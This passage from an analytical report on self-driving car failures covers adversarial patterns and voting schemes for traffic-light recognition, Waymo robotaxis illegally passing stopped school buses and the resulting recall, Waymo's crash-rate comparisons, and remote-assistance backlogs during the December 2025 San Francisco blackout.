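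Removing detections at random is also a mild test, because a junction often has several lights showing the same signal. If the software misses one, it can still use another, but low sun behind the junction can hide them all at once.

Distance errors occur in practice. In one example, rain blurred the image and the software misjudged the distance to a green light. At night, the average relative error in distance rose from 8.8% to 16.0%, and the gap between the software's path and the human's at three seconds grew from 0.88 m to 1.33 m. The poorer distance estimates may have contributed to the wider gap, but darkness also makes other parts of driving harder.

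### Deliberate interference

People can also cause recognition errors on purpose. In *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025), a German team tested whether printed patterns near a traffic light could make a detector classify red as green. The patterns worked against single detectors on four public image datasets. The researchers had full access to the detectors' inner workings, which an attacker targeting a commercial car would probably lack.

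An automated research car on a closed test site was much harder to fool. It combined detections from several cameras over many frames and checked them against a map. If a pattern hid a light that was on the map, the system treated the light's state as unknown. If a detector reported a light where the map had none, the system ignored it. Where two lights governed the lane and only one had a pattern, the system used the correct reading of the other light.

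These defences did not prevent every failure, and the results varied with the conditions. In some runs with a single light, the car classified red as green and did not slow down. In others, its classification switched repeatedly between the two colours, and it alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. Sometimes it recognised the red light only at close range and stopped beyond the stop line.

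Pavlitska and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used lasers to make software misread a traffic light's colour. In 2022, Yan and others aimed a laser at a car's camera, which required the attacker to track the car precisely. In 2024, Bhupathiraju and others aimed one at the traffic light, but they tested only how software classified the light's colour, not whether it could find the light.

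The best defence is a second source of information that the same trick cannot affect, such as a second traffic light or a radio message from the signal. However, an attacker might try to forge the radio message too.

### Voting among several models

Engineers can also run several recognition models side by side and combine their outputs by voting. This helps less when the models make the same mistakes.

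Suppose that three models each misread 2% of lights, and that the vote fails when at least two are wrong. If their errors are independent, the vote fails in

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12% of cases,

which is about 17 times better than a single model. Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a shared cause, such as glare that fools all three. The vote then fails every time the shared cause occurs, which is 1% of cases, plus about 0.03% for independent errors that happen to coincide. The failure rate is 1.03%, so two extra models have only halved it.

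In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested voting on traffic signs rather than lights. They trained three image-recognition networks on German road signs and compared several ways to combine their answers. In a majority vote, each network has one vote. In a weighted soft vote, each network gives a probability for every possible sign, and the system adds these up, giving more weight to networks that make fewer severe errors. Severe errors are those that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80.

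The table shows the results on about 6,300 pictures, first unaltered and then with small changes to the pixels, calculated to mislead the networks.

| Network or vote | Accuracy, unaltered | Severe errors, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Severe errors, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 33 | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 20 | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 16 | 55.47% | 118 |
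| Majority vote | 97.89% | 16 | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 14 | 62.20% | 48 |

On unaltered pictures, the majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best single network. If the three networks had made independent errors, at least two would have been wrong on only about 0.3% of the pictures, or 19. The majority vote was wrong on 2.1%, or about 133, so the networks must have shared many of their errors, as expected of networks trained on the same pictures and given the same image.

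On altered pictures, the majority vote was more accurate than any single network but made almost three times as many severe errors as the best one. This was probably largely because the system used the answer of AlexNet, the weakest network, whenever all three disagreed. The weighted soft vote cut severe errors from 118 to 48. Its advantage on unaltered pictures is less certain. It made 14 severe errors against the best network's 16 in this random split of the data, and 11 against 17 in another.

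If three traffic-light recognition models share one camera, a bad image can cause all three to fail, so a vote among them may not catch the error. The research car in Karlsruhe had a better mix of evidence because it also used a map and a second traffic light, which do not fail for the same reasons as a camera image.

### From single pictures to a moving car

A car sees a traffic light in many frames, and averaging over them helps only if the errors are brief. A bump in the road may blur only a few frames, so the large drop in performance that Lu and colleagues found for motion blur probably overstates the danger to a moving car. Fog, low sun or an unfamiliar horizontal signal can affect the whole approach to the light. Failures under these conditions are more likely to carry over to real driving, because averaging does not remove them.

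More frames also mean more chances to make a mistake. A car that waits at a red light for a minute and reads it ten times a second, with a 1% chance each time of reading it as green, will misread about six of the 600 frames. Under the three-frame vote of Schmidt and colleagues, described earlier, two wrong frames in a row are enough to switch the answer to green. If the errors are independent, this happens in about one wait in 17. Requiring five green frames in a row cuts the chance to about one in 17 million and delays the car by less than half a second when the light really changes. But if the six wrong frames come together, perhaps because a lorry's reflection crosses the lens, even the stricter rule fails. A restart on red, as in some of the Tesla crashes, could happen this way.

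A map helps with a different set of errors. The car can use it to rule out the moon or a rear light as a traffic light, notice that an expected light is missing, and avoid the needless stops in the 30-metre test. A map does not help if the software finds the right light but gets the colour wrong, so the red-green confusion that Bao and colleagues measured would still matter. The rate of confusion over a whole approach to a light could be higher or lower than the rate per picture.

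Amber lights remain poorly tested. The colour swap in *TigAug* leaves them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that their training brought the planned path closer to the human's at amber lights, but they had few examples, and their planners do not track how a light changes over time. A planner that uses only the current colour cannot distinguish a light that has just turned amber from one about to turn red, and a single image cannot show that a light is flashing.

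Tests on real cars can capture effects that tests on stored pictures miss. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that picture-by-picture tests do not show how errors develop as the car drives, and that few researchers have tested disturbances on real moving cars. Its own tests start with recorded data, move to the car's hardware in a test rig, and end with a real car driving itself.

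Timing can matter more than average accuracy. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested in a simulator whether recognition was reliable while the car still had a safe margin. It was unreliable with an altered stop sign and severe sun glare. The same test makes sense for red lights. At 50 km/h, the gentle stop in the earlier amber example takes about 45.5 m, including half a second to react. Software that doesn't recognise red consistently until 30 m from the line may still be right in most frames, especially if the car then waits at the light for a minute, but the car has to brake at about 4.2 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s².

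## Waymo and stopped school buses: when the car moved off too soon

According to Education Week (2026), all 50 US states require traffic to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, though most exempt oncoming traffic on the far side of a median. The stop arm is a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. Traffic must stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds the arm back, because children may be crossing the road.

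Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke the rule against passing stopped school buses from autumn 2025, mostly in Austin, Texas. Typically, a car slowed or stopped for the bus and then moved off too soon, much like the Teslas that restarted at red lights, but a robotaxi has no driver on board to brake. In one case, the car sent a request for help to a remote assistant and moved off because the assistant gave the wrong answer.

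### A signal that moves

A school bus can stop almost anywhere, and its signals are off for most of the day. The car's software therefore cannot use a map to locate these signals in advance, as it can with traffic lights, or to detect that the cameras have missed one.

A flashing red light also has a different meaning on a school bus than at a junction. US drivers treat a flashing red traffic light as a stop sign, so they stop, then go when the way is clear. At a school bus with flashing red lights, they must stay stopped even if the way looks clear. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he would expect software trained end to end to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, though he does not claim that this caused Waymo's problem. Ordinary driving also provides examples of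 the opposite behaviour, since a car stuck behind a stopped city bus should usually go round it.

The lanes a signal applies to also differ, because a school bus on a road without a median stops traffic in every lane, in both directions. The bus's signals change in stages, and in its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked separately about cars that passed a bus preparing to load, loading, or finishing. The software has to interpret a half-extended stop arm, and it cannot determine in advance how long the stop will last.

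### Atlanta, then Austin

The first case to attract attention was in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with no human supervisor on board came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first. It then turned briefly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and turned left again to drive down its other side. On the way it passed close to children getting off. The bus may have blocked the view of its stop arm from the side street, but its red lights were flashing. NHTSA has not published what the software detected.

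NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin school district to review footage from the cameras on its buses. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district police officer who said the bus drivers had not reported any of these passes. The district might never have known about them without the cameras.

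By 20 November, Austin ISD had found 19 violations since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the district's lawyers sent to Waymo that day, describes one car that drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. That does not prove the update failed, because Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November, and some of the five cars may not have had it yet. Waymo refused the district's demand that it stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance.

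### The fault and the recall

Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It also said that its recent software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo formally filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It had already updated them all, so no car had to visit a workshop.

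Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software version released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. With the new version, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

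On this account, the car had detected the bus and was stopped or stopping for it, so the cameras were not to blame. The software, however, prioritized not blocking the bus over the duty to wait for it. A feature meant to prevent unnecessary stops therefore made the car move off when it should have waited. The update gave waiting the higher priority.

Waymo reacted fairly quickly after finding the cause. Its engineers identified the fault in October, a safety committee decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and every affected car had the fix by 17 November. But the company kept its cars on the road around school buses during those weeks. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

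The August release may not explain every violation. It reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and Education Week reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before the release had another cause. Koopman argued that either the fault was old and Waymo had failed to notice it or act on it, or it was new and the miles the cars had already driven safely did not predict how the new software would behave. Waymo's filing supports the second possibility, at least for the fault it describes. The company had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before the release.

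### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

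The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

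A remote worker did give a wrong answer, but the question was about the signals, not whether children were boarding. The NTSB has not explained the mistake. Strobing lights can briefly look dark in a video, and the four vehicles that drove past might have made the signals seem off, but both explanations are guesses. The fault addressed by the December recall did not cause this violation. The car had stopped and was waiting, so ranking its priorities better would not have helped.

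A human assistant in this position is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. The car had already correctly stopped when it sent its question, so "Yes" would only have kept it there, while the "No" it received let it move off. The assistant could save the car from waiting needlessly beside a parked bus, but could not make it any safer.

Suppose cars send this question 1,000 times while a bus is loading, and assistants wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. Ten cars would then drive past children. If the cars waited until their own cameras showed that the arm had folded back, those ten answers would do no harm, but some cars would stay stuck beside buses with nobody boarding. Asking two assistants separately and requiring both to answer "No" would cut the expected number of cars driving past from ten to 0.1, unless the same poor video misled both assistants.

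The software is the other possible check on a remote assistant's advice. The companies told Senator Markey that their cars reject wrong advice, but this car did not. A car asks for help when its own estimate is uncertain, so it may have had no basis for rejecting the advice. Six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the software and its remote assistants use to decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped bus. Waymo's assistants can also answer too late, as they did during the San Francisco blackout.

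### Violations after the fix

To help Waymo solve the problem, Austin's school district provided seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December 2025, and Waymo brought two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said "another two or three violations" followed. He also said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the district's total at 24 violations by mid-January 2026.

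That is five more than on 20 November, eight weeks earlier, and the period included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The rate had fallen from 1.5 a week to about one per school week, a modest improvement for a problem Waymo had called fixed. Another violation followed on 25 March, while children were boarding, and the NTSB added it to its investigation. Waymo told Talk1370, the radio station that reported the violation in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, that it cares "deeply about safety on our roads" and would keep working with the district and the NTSB.

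On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will assess whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) found from the filing that the agency keeps the total confidential. Other published counts are partial. The Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives 19 violations in Austin, the district's figure from a year earlier, and six in Atlanta.

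Most of the cases came after the fix, so the update left a good part of the problem in place. It may still have helped, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period since then is much longer and Waymo's weekly mileage has roughly doubled.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not check this. If true, the lack of citations is better evidence for Austin than for most cities, because Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses. It would mean much less in a district without cameras. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so at the winter rate of about one violation a week, Austin's cameras should have recorded about 20 violations. Recording none could hardly be luck, though Waymo might have achieved it partly by keeping its cars away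 from buses.

As of early December 2026, neither agency has announced a conclusion. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo answers criticism mainly by citing its crash record. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

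To make such comparisons, Waymo divides the number of crashes it has to report to NHTSA by the miles its cars have driven with no human driver. It counts every crash that meets the definition, whoever was at fault. For the human rate, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

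Waymo's latest results cover more than 270 million miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

The table gives the rates behind the previous edition, which covered 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. The last column shows a 95% confidence interval, the range of reductions compatible with the data after allowing for chance. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts as if the human rate were known exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

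| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 83% to 99% |

The interval for serious crashes is wide because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 50 that human drivers would have had. There is still too little data to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

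Chance cannot explain the gap in injury crashes, so any serious objection has to be about the comparison itself, such as its correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human injury rate falls from 3.91 to about 2.66, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 73%, which is still large.

The human rate also varies widely between cities, from 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco to 2.42 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is similar in both, so it is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 62% below it in Los Angeles. The 62% figure is more trustworthy for readers who doubt the San Francisco benchmark. Waymo concedes that no comparison is perfect. For instance, its human mileage data are annual averages, so it cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

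The average human driver is also a lenient standard in some respects, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims from 25.3 million miles to examine the effect of older cars. In a 2026 review of the evidence, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. New cars evidently explain little of the difference. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers only.

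Most of this work comes from Waymo or its partners, though journals have reviewed several of the studies and the crash reports are public. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage data. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but they cannot show how often crashes happen. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

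### Fewer injuries, one broken rule

Even if every figure in the table is right, readers can learn almost nothing from it about school buses. Waymo's advantage comes mainly from common kinds of crash. In the data up to March 2026, its cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 340 that human drivers would have had. That category accounts for nearly half of the total reduction. The school bus violations caused no collisions, so they do not appear in the crash data.

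The illegal passes would barely affect the crash rate even if some had caused injuries. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, Austin's 24 violations would add 0.024 expected injuries, compared with 707 injury crashes avoided. A crash rate averages over everything a fleet does, so the cars can handle a rare situation dangerously without noticeably changing the average.

Assessing how well Waymo's cars obey this rule would require comparing violations per encounter with a loading bus. Waymo has claimed that its cars do better than human drivers here too, and said that they meet school buses thousands of times a week, as Education Week reported. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars may instead be about ten times worse than human drivers.

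In Austin, all drivers together illegally pass the district's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, or roughly 190 times a school week. Waymo's cars did so 1.5 times a week in autumn 2025, about 0.8% of that total. They were better than average only if they made up more than 0.8% of the traffic that met a loading bus, and ten times worse if they made up about 0.08%. Nobody has published the true share. For one robotaxi fleet in a city of about a million people, 0.8% seems high, so Koopman is probably right that Waymo's cars were worse than average, though not necessarily about how much worse.

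Koopman also argues that a person who broke this rule dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because no person drives two million miles a week. But the cars all run the same software, so thousands of them share any fault in it, and the company should be able to correct them all at once. By Koopman's figures, only 2% of the people Austin's cameras catch passing a stopped school bus do it again, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing buses after what he counts as two failed fixes.

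Waymo's refusal to stop driving during school bus hours is easy to defend on injuries alone. In Austin its cars had 0.70 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.35 for human drivers. If Waymo's cars drove 100,000 miles a week during those hours, human drivers making the same trips would have had about one more injury crash every four weeks. Waymo's cars committed about six school bus violations every four weeks. Suspending the service during those hours would therefore have reduced injuries only if at least one in six violations hurt somebody, a far higher rate than anyone assumes.

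But Waymo had options between full service and none. It could have put safety drivers in the cars during those hours, or used bus-tracking apps to route them away from stopped buses, as Koopman suggests. Either measure would have kept most of the benefit while Waymo's engineers worked on the fault.

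## The San Francisco blackout: dark traffic lights and a queue for human help

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes stopped and waited for a remote assistant to confirm that they could go, and the answers came too late. Remote help also failed in Austin three weeks later, when an assistant gave a car the wrong answer beside a school bus.

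### From the first dark lights to the suspension

The main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, when some 130,000 customers had no power, according to figures from the utility PG&E in Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo had detected a few dark signals as early as noon. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours.

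The blackout also hit Waymo's own buildings, so the company began calling cars back to its depots at about 3 p.m. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

Waymo has not explained why the surge came two hours after the outage peaked, so the reasons suggested here are guesses. The sun set just before 5 p.m. that day, and dark signals may have been harder for the cars to recognise on unlit streets. Traffic had probably also got worse by then.

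Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately. "They complied", he said, as quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo does not mention the call and describes the suspension as a response to street conditions.

### 1,593 stops, but not 1,500 stalled cars

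At first, Waymo kept the number of stops confidential. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, its representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The CPUC counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help.

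During those 11 hours, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, so each stopped 1.9 times on average. Some accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave a similar figure.

Waymo's count of 1,593 stops includes some away from dark lights, where congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle held up the car. Even if all of the stops had been at dark lights, the cars would still have made at least 5,400 crossings without a stop that long.

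The count also doesn't show how long the cars were in the way. The stops would total 53 hours if they averaged two minutes each, and 266 hours if they averaged ten. The CPUC asked how long the stops had lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its reply and also declined to give them to city officials.

In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. City officials counted at least 63 retrievals and Waymo counted 62. First responders moved two cars themselves.

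Even a few stops can do a lot of harm. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials said that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo had mentioned none of this in its January filing. The company wrote that it could not speculate about first responders' experience, although its representative had already acknowledged some obstructions.

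While Waymo's cars waited for remote assistants that evening, emergency staff trying to get them moved also had trouble reaching the company by phone. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

### How a queue runs out of control

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent, how long each answer took or how many assistants were free. The inputs in this example are therefore illustrative. Suppose that the cars reach 60 dark signals a minute between them, that ten assistants are available, and that each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds on average. The team's capacity is

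capacity = staff × 60 / seconds per answer = 10 × 60 / 30 = 20 answers per minute

If requests arrive faster than this, the queue grows by the difference every minute, and each new request has to wait for all those ahead of it:

queue after *t* minutes = (requests per minute − capacity) × *t*

wait for a new request = queue / capacity

If the cars ask for help at 40% of the dark signals, 24 requests arrive every minute, four more than the team can answer. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach an assistant. After two hours, it takes 24 minutes, and the wait keeps growing as long as requests arrive at that rate.

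If requests arrive more slowly than the team can answer them, the queue stays short, but cars sometimes wait because several requests happen to arrive at once. The average waits in the first two rows of the table come from a standard formula that the engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges.

| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Requests per minute | Wait before an assistant responds |
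|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | About 1 second |
| 30% | 18 | About 20 seconds |
| 35% | 21 | About 3 minutes after an hour, and rising |
| 40% | 24 | About 12 minutes after an hour, and rising |

Going from 35% to 30% removes only one request in seven, but it replaces a growing queue with a wait of about 20 seconds. A similarly small change in the other direction can make a system that copes well on most days fail suddenly. If an assistant takes 40 seconds instead of 30 to judge a confusing scene, capacity falls to 15 answers a minute, and the queue keeps growing even at 30%.

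A backlog also continues after the surge in requests that caused it ends. If the cars request help at 40% of signals for an hour and then at only 20%, the team needs another half hour to clear the 240 waiting requests, at a net rate of eight a minute.

A real queue can't grow forever, because the fleet has a limited number of cars and a waiting car doesn't reach any more dark signals. But a waiting car can block others, which may then request help too.

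### Was 70 assistants too few?

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty, or one for every 43 cars. The known numbers from the blackout are hard to explain by a shortage of people alone, even though that ratio looks very low.

The 7,000 crossings come to about 24 a minute if spread evenly from 1:09 to 5:55 p.m. If the cars had asked for help at every one, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, about 13 assistants could have handled the average load. The 5 p.m. surge must have been well above the average, but at that rate 70 free assistants could have answered 140 requests a minute.

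Probably far fewer than 70 assistants were free. Waymo's software sends each request only to an assistant certified to handle it, and the team was also serving other cities. Each answer may also have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or cars may have sent more than one request at the same junction. Only Waymo has the data to distinguish between these explanations.

Waymo wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that a car gets its answer on average in "a matter of seconds". This can be true even if cars wait much longer in an emergency, because one bad evening hardly changes an average over millions of trips. Waymo also wrote that if one of its four assistance centres fails, the others take over its work, which protects against losing staff but not against a sudden jump in demand.

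### Which causes the evidence supports

The backlog began with cars requesting human confirmation when their software was uncertain. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo explained that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was young. They had worked in smaller outages. Requiring a car to ask a person about anything unusual is manageable with a few dozen cars, but in a blackout, hundreds of cars encounter the same unusual conditions and send their requests at the same time.

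Waymo accepts that it answered the requests too slowly, and this also contributed. The rule that made the cars request help and then wait was part of their software, so Koopman was only half right when he told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the software.

Koopman also argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble, and this criticism is harder to answer. Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend service. In the 40% case above, 220 requests for help would be waiting after 55 minutes, but only 40 after ten minutes. But suspending rides does not stop the requests at once, because a car returning to a depot still has to cross dark junctions. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves, which at least spread out the crossings.

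Cars blocking one another made things worse. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. He argued that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately. He also suggested that sorting requests poorly could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since set up a kind of triage for operational problems, which suggests that its earlier sorting was not good enough.

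Smith also raised the possibility that the cars rejected the assistants' advice, but no published evidence supports this. Some cars may have been right to stay put. A passenger quoted by Transport Topics thought the many people crossing the street in front of his car had confused it.

### The mobile network, and a precedent from 2023

Many experts first suspected the mobile network, which the blackout had disrupted. There was a precedent in August 2023, when about ten robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. State regulators had voted the day before to let Cruise and Waymo expand. Cruise said that phones at a music festival had congested the mobile network and delayed its messages to the cars. The festival was several miles away, on the other side of the city, but the congestion was apparently enough to leave the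 cars without help. Cruise later shut down its robotaxi service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in a separate accident.

The evidence for a network failure in December 2025 is weaker. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention a network fault. It saw requests surge, whereas a complete loss of connection would have reduced the number it received. Nearly all the stopped cars also drove on later.

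A slow or patchy connection could still have made matters worse. Phone masts often have backup batteries that last some hours, so the network may well have deteriorated late in the afternoon, about when the trouble began. Poor video would have slowed each answer, and in the example above, ten extra seconds per answer was enough to overwhelm the team. Waymo's connection records could show whether this happened, but the company has not published them.

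Other robotaxi companies are of little use for comparison. Elon Musk said that the blackout had not affected Tesla's robotaxis, but those in San Francisco had human drivers on board. It is unclear whether the blackout affected Zoox's small service.

### When nobody answers

Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Many cars did not do this during the blackout, probably because they were still connected and waiting in a queue for help. According to Waymo's filing, the cars wait until an assistant deals with their request.

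Smith considers this a question of what counts as a minimal risk condition, and has argued for four years that SAE's standard should set a minimum. He writes that a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably only a Level 3 system. That would be a serious downgrade for a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

A time limit on waiting for human help would fix part of the problem, and Aurora's trucks already act on their own if nobody answers. A robotaxi at a dark junction could wait for, say, 30 seconds, then either treat the junction as a four-way stop or pull over to the kerb. It would have to choose before entering the junction, because a car that stops in the middle has nowhere safe to wait.

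A car that goes ahead without an answer risks a false go, since the light may be red and the cameras may have missed it. Waymo had chosen to accept more false stops to avoid this.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main technical change is a way to mark part of the city as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This works because an unlit signal is more likely to have lost power during a blackout.

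Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the software wrongly reads one working signal in 1,000 as dark. Only about one of every 11 signals it reads as dark is actually dark, so asking a person makes sense. In a blackout area where 80% of signals are dark, the same reading is right more than 99.9% of the time, and asking nearly always wastes an assistant's attention.

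However, the mark has to be up to date. PG&E restored power district by district, reaching most customers by the following day. If the mark is still in place after the power returns, a car could misread a red signal as a dead one, stop briefly and then drive through it.

Waymo also set up an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which would let it act sooner than it did on 20 December. It gave its hotline staff more training and told the city that it could now bring in more people during major incidents. But Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, could not tell the March hearing how many people it had added. He also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software, as the fire and emergency management departments had recommended.

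Officials have obtained few numbers on staffing. Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote assistants to cars and called the ratio confidential in its letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, although the same letter contains the two figures needed to estimate it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Outsiders need that frequency to do the queue calculation with real inputs, and the number of assistants is of little use without it.

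Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the agency's current rulemaking should address. But while reviewing a separate Waymo request, the agency's staff asked for more detail on how the company protects riders during disruptions. Waymo supplied it in May, according to CPUC (2026).

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reported that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want regulators to require extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size, so that the company has to show it can handle a large-scale failure. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophes. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks together and leave thousands of robotaxis in the way of rescuers.

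A drill would test this better than a written plan. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley recommended in a co-written paper that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Dark traffic lights are not unusual in California, and such a drill could have exposed the confirmation backlog.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

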